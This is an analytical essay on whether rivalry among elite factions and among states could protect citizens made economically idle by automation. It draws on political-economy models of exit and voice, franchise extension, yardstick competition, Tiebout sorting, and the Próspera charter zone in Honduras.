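# Can competition among states and elites protect citizens whose labor is no longer needed?

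## How ordinary people have held power over their rulers

Ordinary people have leverage when they can harm rulers who neglect them or withhold something those rulers want. In modern states, much of that leverage has come from work. People grow the food, staff the factories and offices, pay the taxes and fill the armies, so a government that starves them or drives them abroad usually becomes poorer and weaker. They can also revolt. This leverage has never guaranteed decent treatment, but it has given even selfish rulers some reason to pay for schools, courts and clean water.

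If machines came to do most of the work, rulers would lose much of their reason to look after ordinary people. Competition might give them another. States compete for investment, residents, military strength and reputation, and a state might treat people well because foreigners are watching, even if it doesn't need their labor. Within each country, the elite, meaning the people who control government, the armed forces or large fortunes, splits into factions that compete for power. A faction short of allies might court people whose labor it doesn't need.

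Economically idle citizens are those whose work adds little or nothing to output or state revenue, whatever the reason. Examples include a retired bus driver and an accountant whose job a program now does. Protecting them could mean keeping them fed, housed and safe, or it could mean leaving them a say in government, and a ruler might do one without the other. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how artificial intelligence might gradually erode human influence, distinguishes similarly between absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs, and relative disempowerment, in which they may live comfortably but can no longer steer the economy or the state.

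### What rulers want from people

Rulers have wanted five things from ordinary people: work, taxes, military service, everyday compliance with the law, and political support. If machines did the work, rulers would no longer need human labor and would lose most of the revenue from taxing it. If machines also did the fighting, rulers would no longer need military service. Compliance would still matter, though rulers might secure it more cheaply by force. Political support does not depend on work.

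Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers' dependence on their subjects may have done more than elections to keep states roughly in line with what people want. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced responsive institutions to rulers' need for resources from their subjects. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and widen political rights. On this account, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later by investing in education.

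Taxes on wages would shrink along with wages, and governments would turn to taxing the profits of whoever owned the machines. Citizens without work could still pay sales tax, but only with money that the state or some owner had given them, so the treasury would gain little or nothing from them. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil revenue or other income that depends little on its own people's work. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and powerful families, and it has less need to bargain with everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues add that replacing wages with public payments would reverse the old dependence, giving the state economic leverage over the recipients.

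Replacing soldiers would require a separate technical advance, autonomous weapons, since software that can do an accountant's job cannot hold a bridge. According to Kulveit and colleagues, armies and police forces restrain governments in two ways. A government that badly mistreats the population from which it recruits risks a coup, or risks soldiers standing aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints.

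It is harder to say whether automation would weaken people's power to withhold everyday compliance. Governments rely on most people obeying most laws without being forced to, and they would still do so if the population had no jobs. Citizens without jobs can still block roads, cut cables and refuse to leave their homes. But they might become easier to control. If machines can watch a whole city and predict where a protest will form, rulers need less public goodwill to keep order. How much less depends on surveillance and policing technology, and a country could automate its offices long before it automated its police.

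The remaining source of leverage is political support. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, so in a country with honest elections this leverage could survive complete automation. But elections may not stay honest, because rulers who no longer need voters for anything else would lose less by weakening the vote, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. In an autocracy, "support" may mean little more than the absence of revolt.

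### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how people use whatever leverage they have. It describes two responses to a firm, an organization or a state that is getting worse. The first is exit, in which customers buy elsewhere and citizens emigrate or credibly threaten to. The second is voice, in which people stay and try to change things from within by voting, protesting or petitioning. Managers and rulers can learn from exit that something is wrong, but they learn from voice what it is.

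Exit and voice can work against each other. Hirschman's example was a declining public school. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and the public school loses its sharpest critics without gaining any financial reason to improve. Hirschman noted that Latin American governments had long used the same effect by encouraging their opponents to go into exile, where they could do less harm. In East Germany in 1989, however, exit strengthened voice. As more people left, others who wanted to stay went into the streets to demand change.

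Hirschman wrote in words, and it took a later model to show exactly when a threat to leave has any force. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned the idea into a game between a government and one citizen, or one group of citizens. The game starts after the government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen, such as a service, some income or a civil right. The citizen can

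- leave, and receive *E*, the value of the best alternative;
- accept the loss, and receive 0;
- protest, at a cost of *c*.

If the citizen protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores the protest. If it ignores the protest, the citizen then leaves or stays. A citizen who stays is worth *L* to the government, whether through investment, votes or the legitimacy that loyal citizens give it.

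The solution comes from reasoning backward. After a failed protest, the citizen leaves only if *E* is greater than 0. If the government knows the citizen will stay, it refuses to give in, because it then keeps both what it took and the citizen, for a total of 1 + *L*. If it knows the citizen will leave, it gets *L* by giving in and 1 by refusing, so it gives in only when *L* is greater than 1. The citizen can foresee this, and so protests only if winning is worth at least as much as leaving at once, that is, if 1 − *c* is at least *E*.

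Suppose the government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen. Leaving is worth 0.2 to the citizen, protesting would take 0.3 off the citizen's payoff, and the citizen's loyalty is worth *L* = 3 to the government. The citizen protests, and the government gives back what it took, so the citizen ends up with 0.7. Now suppose a machine takes over the citizen's work, so that *L* falls to 0.5, while the citizen's courage and options stay the same. The government would now rather lose the citizen than give back the 1, so protest is pointless and the citizen leaves for 0.2.

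Citizens hold this power only if the government depends on them and they have somewhere else to go. Being useful is not enough if people cannot leave. Slaveholders depended heavily on the people they enslaved, and used law and violence to keep them from leaving. A good alternative is not enough either, because a government that can do without someone will let that person go.

Rivalry can matter in this model for two reasons. First, Clark, Golder and Golder define exit more broadly than emigration, to include voting against the incumbent or moving one's savings. Someone who could never get a foreign visa may still have an exit if there is a second party to vote for. Second, *L* is specific to a government and a group, so rulers who have no use for the unemployed may face a rival faction that needs their votes. Automation lowers *L* by removing work and taxes. The hope is that competitors will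 keep *L* high for other reasons, or keep giving people an exit.

The model also implies that citizens' silence is poor evidence of how much their rulers need them. Governments ignore people who have no credible exit, whether or not they depend on them, so the silence of people in North Korea does not show that the regime could manage without them. East Germany's rulers also looked secure and fairly independent of their citizens for decades.

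### When another person is a gain, and when a cost

Whether rivalry helps idle citizens depends largely on whether the rivals gain or lose from each extra person. When extra people are a burden, the competitor who sheds them gets ahead. Clark, Golder and Golder assume that *L*, the net value of a citizen's support to the government, is always above zero. Their game therefore leaves out citizens who cost a government more than their support is worth. For these citizens *L* would be negative, and the government would welcome their threat to leave.

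The nineteenth-century American territories show why it matters what governments compete for. Some western territories gave married women stronger property rights partly to attract women as residents, because a larger population helped a territory become a state. States in the Northeast passed similar laws, but in good part because of demand for women's labor in industry and domestic service. Machines that did the factory work and housework would have removed that motive, but not the western territories' reason to attract women, who counted toward statehood whether or not they earned a wage.

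| What rivals compete for | Who competes | What they gain from an idle citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Parties and elite factions | A full vote, as long as elections are honest and the citizen may vote |
| Residents | States, regions and cities | A gain where headcount brings seats or grants; otherwise usually a net cost in benefits and services |
| Reputation | Governments that want standing abroad | Credit for treating the person well, or less blame, if outsiders notice and care |
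| Capital | Governments that court investors | Little: a customer, if someone else supplies the income, but also a reason for higher taxes |
| Military strength | States and their armed forces | Little once machines fight, apart from calm at home; the person's upkeep competes with weapons for money |

Citizens who do not work are worth as much as anyone else only in the competition for votes. They are worth somewhat less in the competition for reputation, where treating them well helps a competitor only if others notice. Stronger competition for capital and military strength could easily leave them worse off, because a government that spends heavily on people who produce nothing has less left over than a rival that does not. Within a single country, the same person can also benefit one competitor and cost another money. For example, a party can win a person's vote with a pension funded by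 taxpayers, some of whom are rich enough to move abroad.

### How far labor displacement has gone

Widespread loss of work is still a hypothesis. In the United States, unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and 59.3% of people aged 16 and over had jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation News Release* (2026). *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the labor force had shrunk by 1 million in a year. But one economist quoted there took the same figures as a sign of full employment, and the headline numbers do not separate the effects of AI from other causes. AI capabilities are improving much faster than the job figures are changing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon",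 the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached several working days on tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Ordinary office work may also be harder for models than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

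About four in ten American adults already do no paid work, and most of them are retired, studying, ill or caring for someone. Their treatment is a poor guide to what would happen if almost nobody worked, because they live among workers, often in the same household, and workers who vote for pensions expect to draw them one day. No country has yet had to decide how to treat a population in which almost nobody works, except perhaps a few oil states, whose citizens rely on foreigners to do much of the work. The historical evidence therefore comes mostly from groups that were weak, or that rulers had little need for, in societies where other people's labor still mattered.

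There are three main views of how rivalry would affect people whose labor is no longer needed. One is that elite factions in need of allies will extend rights and benefits to outsiders. Rival parties may have extended the right to vote for this reason, even when the outsiders could not have forced the change. Another is that competing with other states for residents, allies and reputation will lead states to treat people better. The skeptical view is that competition protects only people who are useful or feared, and that an idle population would be neither.

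## The case that rival elites extend rights

Members of an elite often lose more to one another than to the people below them. When few people can vote, politicians can stay in office by paying off part of the elite, and the rest of the elite helps pay for it. The elite members who are left out have a reason to want more people to have the vote.

Lizzeri and Persico (2004) modeled this argument in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*. In the leading earlier models, elites gave up some power because they feared revolution. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, people without the vote have no power, but a majority of the elite may still vote to enfranchise them.

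### Too many voters to bribe

Their simplest example is an election between two parties in a country of 300 people, each with 1 unit of money. Only half of the people, the elite, can vote. The government can spend all 300 units on a public good, such as clean water, which benefits everyone in a place and cannot be aimed at chosen supporters. Here the public good is worth *G* = 3 to each person. Alternatively, the government can make targeted transfers by taking everyone's money and giving it to people of its choice. The first party announces its plan, the second party responds, and each voter backs the party that promises them more.

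Suppose the first party promises clean water. The second can promise slightly more than 3 units each to almost 100 voters and nothing to anyone else, which uses up the 300 units and wins two thirds of the elite. The first party can foresee this but has no better option. If it promised transfers, its rival could drop a few of the recipients and use their money to outbid the first party for nearly everyone else. So the country gets no clean water. About 100 members of the elite get 3 units each, and the other 50 lose the unit they started with.

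If all 300 people can vote, the same bribe still buys 100 votes, but these are only a third of the total, so the second party does better by promising clean water too. Everyone then gets 3. No member of the elite loses, and 50 gain a great deal. A member who did not know which group they would land in could expect 2 under the narrow franchise and 3 under universal suffrage.

The result holds when *G* is between 2 and 4. Below 2, the elite would do better to divide all the country's money among its own members. At 4 or more, the bribe would reach no more than half of the elite, and the parties would provide clean water without any reform.

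Extending the vote can benefit the elite even when the new voters contribute no money. In this example the government also spends the excluded people's money, but in a variation that is not in the paper, the 150 excluded people have none. The country then has only 150 units, and the public good uses all of them and is worth 1.5 to each person. Under the narrow franchise, a party wins by promising just over 1.5 to almost 100 voters, again two thirds of the elite. Under universal suffrage that promise wins only a third of the votes, so everyone gets the public good instead. All of the elite now gets 1.5 each, up from two thirds before. The elite gains because there are now too many voters for a party to win by paying them individually, provided the water costs no more when more people drink it.

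In Lizzeri and Persico's full model, some members of the elite lose from reform. Voters have party loyalties, and money sways some of them more easily than others. Parties spend their transfers on the easily swayed, while the most loyal voters may get only the public good. If the electorate doubles, a given sum in transfers buys half as large a share of the vote, but the public good appeals to new voters as much as to old ones. Parties therefore shift spending toward the public good, which benefits loyal voters at the expense of swing voters. If the public good is valuable enough, most of the elite receives no transfers even before reform, and a majority favors it.

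This majority doesn't elect a party that promises cleaner water, because a party that made this promise would lose more swing voters than it gained from its rival's loyal supporters. Parties are also slow to propose a wider franchise, because reform helps the voters they least need to court. They propose it only if those voters care enough about the future to desert their usual party over the issue.

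### When the new voters need money

The argument fails if there is no public good. Under Lizzeri and Persico's Theorem 1, the whole elite opposes extending the franchise if politics is only about dividing money, because each new voter takes a share of a fixed sum and leaves less for existing voters.

Economically idle citizens fit both cases. They want clean water and safe streets as much as anyone, but many would also need an income, and a weekly payment is a division of money. The example of the country where the excluded have nothing changes if each of them, needing to eat, would rather have 0.5 units in cash than the public good (an assumption that is also not in the paper). Under universal suffrage, a party could then win all 150 of them with 75 units and spend the other 75 on about 50 members of the elite. It would get two thirds of the vote, the country would get no clean water, and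 about 100 members of the elite would get nothing. The elite's average would fall from 1 under the narrow franchise to 0.5, so the elite would refuse to extend the vote.

Lizzeri and Persico also argue that an elite able to pick its new voters would choose richer people over poorer ones, because an extra unit of money matters less to richer people and so promises sway them less. By that logic, the elite would find it safer to enfranchise idle people who had savings, or a pension that elections couldn't change, and would have the least reason to enfranchise destitute people, who most need the vote.

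Income support would be more like a public good if the elite also benefited from it, for example because it reduced crime or kept shops in business. The elite might also find it worth paying for if they feared revolt, though citizens would then be relying on an old form of leverage. Otherwise, in Lizzeri and Persico's model, idle citizens would probably share in any public goods the elite wanted for itself but would be unlikely to receive an income.

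### Sewers and poor relief in Britain

Lizzeri and Persico's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century Britain. Parliament widened the franchise for its own elections in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and also reformed town government during this period. Drainage had not kept up with the rapid growth of towns. In the 1830s, life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years, more than ten years below the national average. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32 and 62,000 in 1848–49, and the rich could not count on escaping it. The statistician William Farr warned in 1838 that epidemics from London's poor east end "travel to the west and prove fatal". Many of the closed corporations that ran the towns spent their funds on feasts or let land cheaply to their own members.

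Some reformers saw the problem much as it appears in the model. In 1822 Lord John Russell, a Whig politician and later prime minister, counted how members of Parliament had voted on projects he considered wasteful. Members for boroughs with fewer than 500 people had backed them by 19 votes to 1, while those for boroughs with more than 5,000 had opposed them by 66 to 47. Russell was campaigning for reform and chose which projects to call wasteful, so his count is better evidence of what reformers believed than of what small electorates did.

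Public spending then changed roughly as the model predicts. Local governments' share of all government spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, filtered water and paved, drained roads. Poor relief fell from a peak of 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. By 1890 local governments were spending five times as much as in 1820, but only 12% of it went to poor relief.

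As other voting rights expanded, poor people lost influence over poor relief. In some parishes, crowds of them had been able to attend the meetings that set relief and vote for more of it. Laws of 1818–19 and 1834 gave wealthier residents up to six votes each, and a substantial tax increase came to require the consent of two thirds of the property owners. The British elite gave many workers the vote but withheld it until 1917 from people who received public assistance, the group most like citizens whose labor is no longer needed.

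Lizzeri and Persico regard their model as a complement to explanations based on fear of revolution. They also concede that the spending figures miss some gains to the poor. After 1867 the law recognized trade unions and legalized strikes, which probably raised wages, and transfers did grow after the 1890s.

Studies of individual towns raise a more serious difficulty. In the model, extending the franchise should raise spending on public goods, or at least not lower it. Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2008), in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise*, compared about 75 English and Welsh boroughs between 1868 and 1886. They found that a wider franchise went with less spending on sanitation where fewer than 40% of men could vote, and with more spending above that level. They attribute the lower spending to middle-class taxpayers, who did not want to pay for the sewers that urban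 elites had pushed for.

Chapman (2024), in *Gradual Franchise Extensions and Government Spending in Nineteenth-Century England*, found the opposite pattern in 150 towns between 1867 and 1900. Spending on public goods was highest where about half of men could vote, and beyond that point it fell by as much as a quarter of the typical town's spending. Taxes and spending also grew more slowly in towns where national reforms had brought in poor voters. Chapman attributes the disagreement with Aidt and colleagues to a larger and more complete data set, which is a good reason to give Chapman's result more weight.

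Chapman presents this as evidence against Lizzeri and Persico, but it counts against only part of their argument, since spending did rise when the middle class got the vote, but not when the poor did. Chapman argues that poor households voted for lower taxes because they needed money for things like food more than they needed sewers. Idle citizens who paid no tax would not have that motive, but they could have a stronger reason to oppose such spending. Victorian town councils could not legally pay welfare, so they could only give poor voters more money by cutting taxes. Where a government can pay cash benefits, voters without an income may see spending on sewers as money that could have gone to them.

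### Dangers the rich can avoid

The elite gains from a wider franchise only if it also benefits from what the new voters make politicians provide. In the variation where the excluded have no money, the public good must be worth more than 1 to each member of the elite, because each has 1 if they keep their own money. If the rich can buy water filters and private doctors, public sanitation might be worth only an extra 0.8 to each of them. They would then rather keep the money, however much sanitation would help everyone else.

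Rich Victorians found it hard to protect themselves in this way. Many people thought that foul air carried disease, and no house could keep it out. But the shared danger shrank as sewers reduced disease. Lizzeri and Persico cite the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson, who found that death rates differed less by class in the early nineteenth century than in the early twentieth, after sanitary reformers had made progress against waterborne disease. An elite that supports public health out of fear for itself may lose interest once its own neighborhoods are safe.

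Schools were another shared benefit. Industry needed more skilled workers in the second half of the century, and Lizzeri and Persico suggest that employers may have accepted a wider franchise partly because it would move public money from patronage into education. Local spending on education rose eightfold between 1881 and 1905. Employers would lose that motive if they no longer needed workers, but the rich would still have a reason to support sewers as long as diseases spread from poor districts to their own.

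### Parties that choose their voters

An elite faction may also want new voters because those voters agree with it. Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, modeled an elite of landowners and capitalists, each with its own party. The government can tax incomes to pay for railways, schools and other aids to industry. Landowners want none of this spending, capitalists want some, and industrial workers want even more than the typical capitalist because it raises their wages. Before each election, the party in power decides how much a worker must earn to vote.

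The capitalists' party extends the franchise only until the middle-ranking capitalist holds the deciding vote. In a country with 100 landowners and 120 capitalists, it would admit about 100 industrial workers, enough to cancel out the landowners. Admitting more would push taxes higher than the party wants. The landowners' party either keeps all workers out or, if it expects farm workers to side with it and outnumber industrial workers, gives everyone the vote.

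The paper reviews eleven countries and finds that factions extended the vote in some cases and blocked its extension in others. Otto von Bismarck introduced universal male suffrage in the North German Confederation in 1867 and in the German Empire in 1871, expecting loyal country voters to outvote the liberals. Chilean conservatives extended the vote to poorer farming people in 1874 for similar reasons. In Denmark, the Liberals came to power in 1901 and then blocked changes that would have enfranchised supporters of the Social Democrats. Factions also disenfranchised existing voters, as French conservatives did to 2.8 million men in 1850.

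The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson object to partisan explanations of this sort because the British governments that passed the reforms of 1867 and 1884 seem to have lost the next elections. The objection is weaker against Llavador and Oxoby's model, in which both parties adopt whatever the deciding voter wants and each wins half the time, so a party that changes who can vote may lose the election and still get its policy.

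The alliance between capitalists and workers depends on wages, which idle citizens don't earn. Idle citizens would need to share some other interest with a faction. For example, landlords might support public payments to them if the money came from taxes on machine owners and much of it was spent on rent. Such an alliance would last only as long as the landlords needed the votes. Once they had enough votes to defeat the machine owners, they would have no reason to enfranchise anyone else.

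### Votes as insurance

Rival elites might agree to extend the vote because neither knows which will be stronger later. Ghosal and Proto (2008) modeled two elites competing for a fixed amount of wealth in *Democracy, Collective Action and Intra-elite Conflict*. If the elites rule alone, whichever turns out stronger takes everything, and it can break any earlier promise to share. If they let the majority vote and organize, the majority sides with the weaker elite, because the stronger one would give the majority nothing, and the stronger elite can no longer take everything.

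Suppose the wealth is worth 1, each elite has an even chance of being the stronger, and an elite values wealth at its square root, so the first part of a fortune matters more to it than the last. Without the majority, an elite gets either 1 or 0, for an average value of 0.5. Suppose that with the majority involved, the stronger elite keeps 0.65, the weaker 0.30 and the majority 0.05. The average value for each elite rises to about 0.68. Together the elites give up a twentieth of the wealth so that neither risks losing everything.

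The bargain requires the elites to be fairly evenly matched, because an elite that expects to win doesn't need insurance. The majority must be able to form parties or other organizations, since in this model voting changes nothing without organization. The poor must also be willing to join whichever elite is weaker. Ghosal and Proto argue that in Nigeria after independence, ethnic loyalties tied the poor to particular leaders instead.

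India is the model's main example of success. An assembly chosen by only about a tenth of the population voted unanimously for universal suffrage, at a time when landowners and urban industrialists were often in conflict. When Prime Minister Indira Gandhi imposed emergency rule in 1975, opposition parties allied with poor voters, and she lost the 1977 election. But when the assembly voted for universal suffrage, the Congress party, which had led the independence movement, already had a mass following and had been calling for universal suffrage since the 1930s. Indian elites may have extended the vote to keep a promise to an organized public, a factor the model's explanation does not require.

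India also shows how little the majority may get. In the model, the majority's share can be tiny, as long as it makes organizing worthwhile. Only 6.3% of Indians over 25 had completed the first level of schooling in 1960, and only 8.5% had in 1990, after four decades of democracy.

This bargain doesn't require the majority to work. The weaker elite values the majority for what the two could take together from the stronger elite, which Ghosal and Proto suggest measuring by what each side could seize in a civil war. Idle citizens could still change the outcome of a war fought by people. But if machines did the fighting, an elite that was short of machines would gain little from the citizens' support.

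## The case that rival states treat people better

Other governments might protect people whom no faction at home needs by giving them something to compare their own government with, and perhaps somewhere to go. A government that treats people worse than its neighbors do risks losing their approval or driving them to leave.

### Comparing one government with another

Voters whose taxes go up usually cannot tell whether costs have risen or the government is wasting money, but they can compare their taxes with those in neighboring states. *Incumbent Behavior* (1995), by the economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case, models this comparison. Suppose taxes rise by 5% in one state. If they also rise by 5% in neighboring states, costs have probably risen across the region, and voters forgive the governor. If the neighbors' taxes stay flat, voters suspect waste and elect someone else. A governor who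 wants another term therefore has to keep taxes close to the neighbors', even if nobody moves across the border.

Economists call this yardstick competition. In *Theories of Interjurisdictional Competition*, Kenyon classes it as a form of what Hirschman called "voice" rather than "exit", because citizens use what they learn about other places to judge their own politicians.

Besley and Case tested the model on American states between 1960 and 1988. Governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose the next election, but less so if neighboring states had raised theirs too. Governors followed their neighbors' tax changes only if they could run again. Shared recessions and oil prices would not explain this difference. They would often lead neighboring states to change taxes together whatever voters thought, but they would also have affected states whose governors were barred from another term.

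Spending may follow a similar pattern. Kenyon cites Case, Hines and Rosen, who found that when similar states spent another dollar, a state raised its own spending by 70 cents. Surprisingly, their best measure of similarity was the share of the population that was Black. Kenyon doubts that any single measure could identify every state's rivals.

Yardstick competition can help citizens without work because it does not require anyone to want their labor. Suppose a government pays them $900 a month and says the country can afford no more. If an equally rich neighbor pays $1,200, they have reason to doubt that claim and can vote against the government. But other voters may compare taxes instead, as voters in Besley and Case's study did, and a government that competes to keep taxes low has less to spend on people who pay none. The comparison also fails if every government cuts support at once,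 because voters then have no better neighbor to point to and may blame the cuts on a shock that nobody could prevent.

Governments that never face an election can also lose support when their people compare them with rival states. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from how a government is chosen, from output legitimacy, which comes from what it delivers. An autocracy has little input legitimacy, so it has more to lose if its people see a rival delivering more. Competition between communist and capitalist states may have expanded welfare programs for this reason.

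But seeing a richer rival does not always turn people against their rulers. West German television reached most of East Germany except the area around Dresden. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared viewers with non-viewers in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) and found that access to Western television made people more satisfied with life in East Germany, probably because they watched it mostly for entertainment.

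### Moving to a better town

Tiebout (1956) argued in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* that people reveal which public services they want by choosing where to live. This gives governments information they can't reliably get by asking, because anyone who expects to pay according to their answer has a reason to understate what they want and hope to enjoy the service anyway.

Suppose two towns each have 500 families and 500 retired couples. (The numbers are not Tiebout's.) Each town runs a school, which costs $2,000 a year per household, and a beach with lifeguards, which costs $1,000, so every household pays $3,000 a year in tax. A family values the school at $3,000 and the beach at $500, so it gains $500. A retired couple values the beach at $1,500 and the school at nothing, so it loses $1,500.

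Now one town closes its beach and cuts its tax to $2,000. The other closes its school and cuts its tax to $1,000. Families move to the school town, where each is $1,000 better off, and retired couples move to the beach town, where each is $500 better off. Ignoring the cost of moving, everyone gains, and nobody had to vote or answer a survey.

Families can also punish bad government by moving, but two towns are too few to make this work well. If the mayor of the school town starts taking an extra $600 from each household to give to friends, a family there is still $400 ahead. It would be $500 behind in the beach town, so it stays. The mayor could take almost $1,500 before families preferred the beach. If there were a third town with the same school and an honest mayor, families would leave over any amount larger than the cost of moving. As *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United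 States* (2024) puts the argument, competition drives out wasteful or self-serving local governments much as it drives out inefficient firms.

Tiebout's model rests on seven assumptions:

- People can move freely, and they go to the town that suits them best.
- They know what each town provides and charges.
- They have many towns to choose from.
- Jobs do not restrict where they live. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
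- One town's services neither help nor harm other towns.
- Each town has a best size, at which its services cost least per resident, because something such as the beach cannot grow.
- Towns below their best size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to lose them.

How well the model fits depends on the place. Kenyon reports that William Fischel studied 25 American urban areas and found that the four largest suburbs held less than 40% of the land in 15 of them, which leaves residents plenty of choice. William Hoyt, who also counted central cities, found that a few governments dominated the largest areas. Countries fit the model much worse than suburbs do, because there are only about 200 of them and they decide whom to admit.

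The assumption about dividends is unrealistic for workers, but it would fit a society in which machines did the work. A nurse may put up with a badly run town because her job is at the hospital there. Someone who lives on shares, or on a payment that arrives wherever they live, has no such tie, so these people could be the most mobile residents. Towns would have reason to court them, since each newcomer would bring money to pay local taxes.

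The outcome changes if the town itself has to supply the income, or even just the services. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 households in the school town can pay nothing. The other 900 must then pay about $2,222 each instead of $2,000, and a rival town can charge less by keeping such households out. Tiebout's towns can do this through zoning laws and "implicit agreements among realtors", which hold a town's population steady once it reaches its best size. Tiebout also notes that people choose a town partly to live among "nice" neighbors.

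### Leaving without a vote

Exit may help people who would have little influence by speaking up. In *Voting with Your Feet* (2011), the political theorist Mark Warren argues that democratic theorists have been too quick to leave the study of exit to economists. Someone with little education and no allies may never win an argument at a public meeting but can still leave, and officials who lose money or standing when people leave have a reason to listen before they go. Warren wants democracies to build exit into their institutions alongside the vote.

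The legal scholar Ilya Somin goes further in *Free to Move* (2020), arguing that people have more reason to inform themselves when choosing where to live than when voting. One ballot has roughly a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, while people who choose where to live get what they choose. Somin's best example is the migration of Black Americans out of the South in the early twentieth century. Southern states had taken away most Black citizens' votes, and many of the migrants had little schooling, but they learned enough about conditions elsewhere to leave in large numbers. Some Southern authorities made concessions to keep others from following.

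Exit did protect people here who had almost no voice. But the concessions came because white Southerners wanted Black workers' labor. In Clark, Golder and Golder's model, *L* was high. The example doesn't show that a government would make concessions to keep people whose labor it didn't need.

People who can't move might benefit from those who can. A few careful shoppers keep prices down for everyone, and *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* argues, using a survey of more than 500 households, that informed movers put similar pressure on local governments. That works if everybody gets the same terms. A supermarket charges all shoppers the same prices, but a government can give engineers a tax break and neglect the neighborhoods where they don't live.

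Dye (1990), in *The Policy Consequences of Intergovernmental Competition*, denies that competition is bad for the poor by nature. Most voters dislike seeing hunger and homelessness, and many want insurance against their own bad luck. Governments that compete to please them will therefore provide some welfare. For Dye, the right test is whether competition brings welfare closer to what the middle-ranking voter wants, not whether it raises or lowers it. (Whether competition has in fact pushed benefits down is a separate dispute.)

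In Dye's own evidence, though, states with more poor people tended to spend less on welfare, which Dye reads as a sign that taxpayers become less willing to help as the number of recipients grows. If so, a country where 5% of people were idle might treat them better than one where 40% were. If idle people became a majority, they could outvote the taxpayers but would have to keep them from leaving.

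### New places to move to

Supporters of competition among governments can try to found new ones. The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009. A poor country would set aside empty land and write a charter of rules for it, and a foreign government with a good reputation would enforce the rules. Romer pointed to Hong Kong under British rule, and imagined Canada running a city at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. Anyone willing to live under the charter could move in. Rising land values and ordinary taxes would help pay for the city. Residents might have no vote at first, and the rules would be legitimate because people had chosen to live under them.

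Seasteading would put new communities on the ocean, beyond national waters. Patri Friedman and Wayne Gramlich founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with money from the investor Peter Thiel. They imagined floating homes that could detach from one community and join another, so residents could easily leave a bad government by moving their homes. Whoever owned the platform would set the rules and decide who could rent or buy space. So far existing states have allowed little of this. French Polynesia signed an agreement with the institute in 2017 and then let it lapse, and in 2019 the Thai navy removed a couple's floating home off Phuket.

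In *The Network State* (2022), the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan suggested starting new states online and acquiring land later. A founder gathers people around a shared moral idea, the members pool money to buy property in several countries, and the community eventually seeks diplomatic recognition. The founder leads under rules that members accept by digital contract, and members can leave if they no longer like the rules. Because the community chooses whom to admit and its members pay for the land and running costs, belonging to a network state would be more like joining a club than being born a citizen.

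### Próspera

Honduras has gone furthest in trying out such ideas. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to the project, recounts that Congress changed the constitution in 2011 to allow charter cities on Romer's model. In October 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the law. Two months later Congress removed four of the judges who had opposed it, and in January 2013 it amended the constitution again to create very similar zones, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. A detailed law followed later that year. Romer had already left, complaining that the government had bypassed the commission meant to oversee the cities. Private companies took the role that his plan had given to a trusted foreign government.

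The best known of them is Honduras Próspera Inc., an American company formed in 2017, whose zone on the island of Roatán dates from that December. Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), its main filing in a case against Honduras, describes a plan to profit from developing and selling land and from charging a fee for what the company calls "governance-as-a-service". The company says it raised more than $166 million. Both sources of income give it a reason to make the zone attractive, as the theory of exit predicts.

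Residents have few other means of influence for now. Próspera ZEDE's *Amended and Restated Charter & Bylaws* (2026) provides for a council of nine and gives residents the right to choose a majority of its members, including the technical secretary, who is the zone's chief executive. But Impunity Observer explains that residents get those votes only when the zone reaches "high population density", which the charter defines as more residents per square kilometer than the rural Honduran average of about 35. The council list that Próspera ZEDE publishes includes the technical secretary, four members for the company and two for property owners, but none for residents.

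In late 2021 Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro, a left-wing candidate who had campaigned against the zones. Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022 but never completed the constitutional amendment needed for full repeal. The company requested arbitration that December, according to *Honduras Próspera Inc. et al v. Republic of Honduras*, from ICSID, the World Bank body that hears disputes between investors and states. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled against the zones' legal basis, according to Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024). Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* adds that the court held that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. The company calls the court stacked and says that earlier judges had upheld the zones three times.

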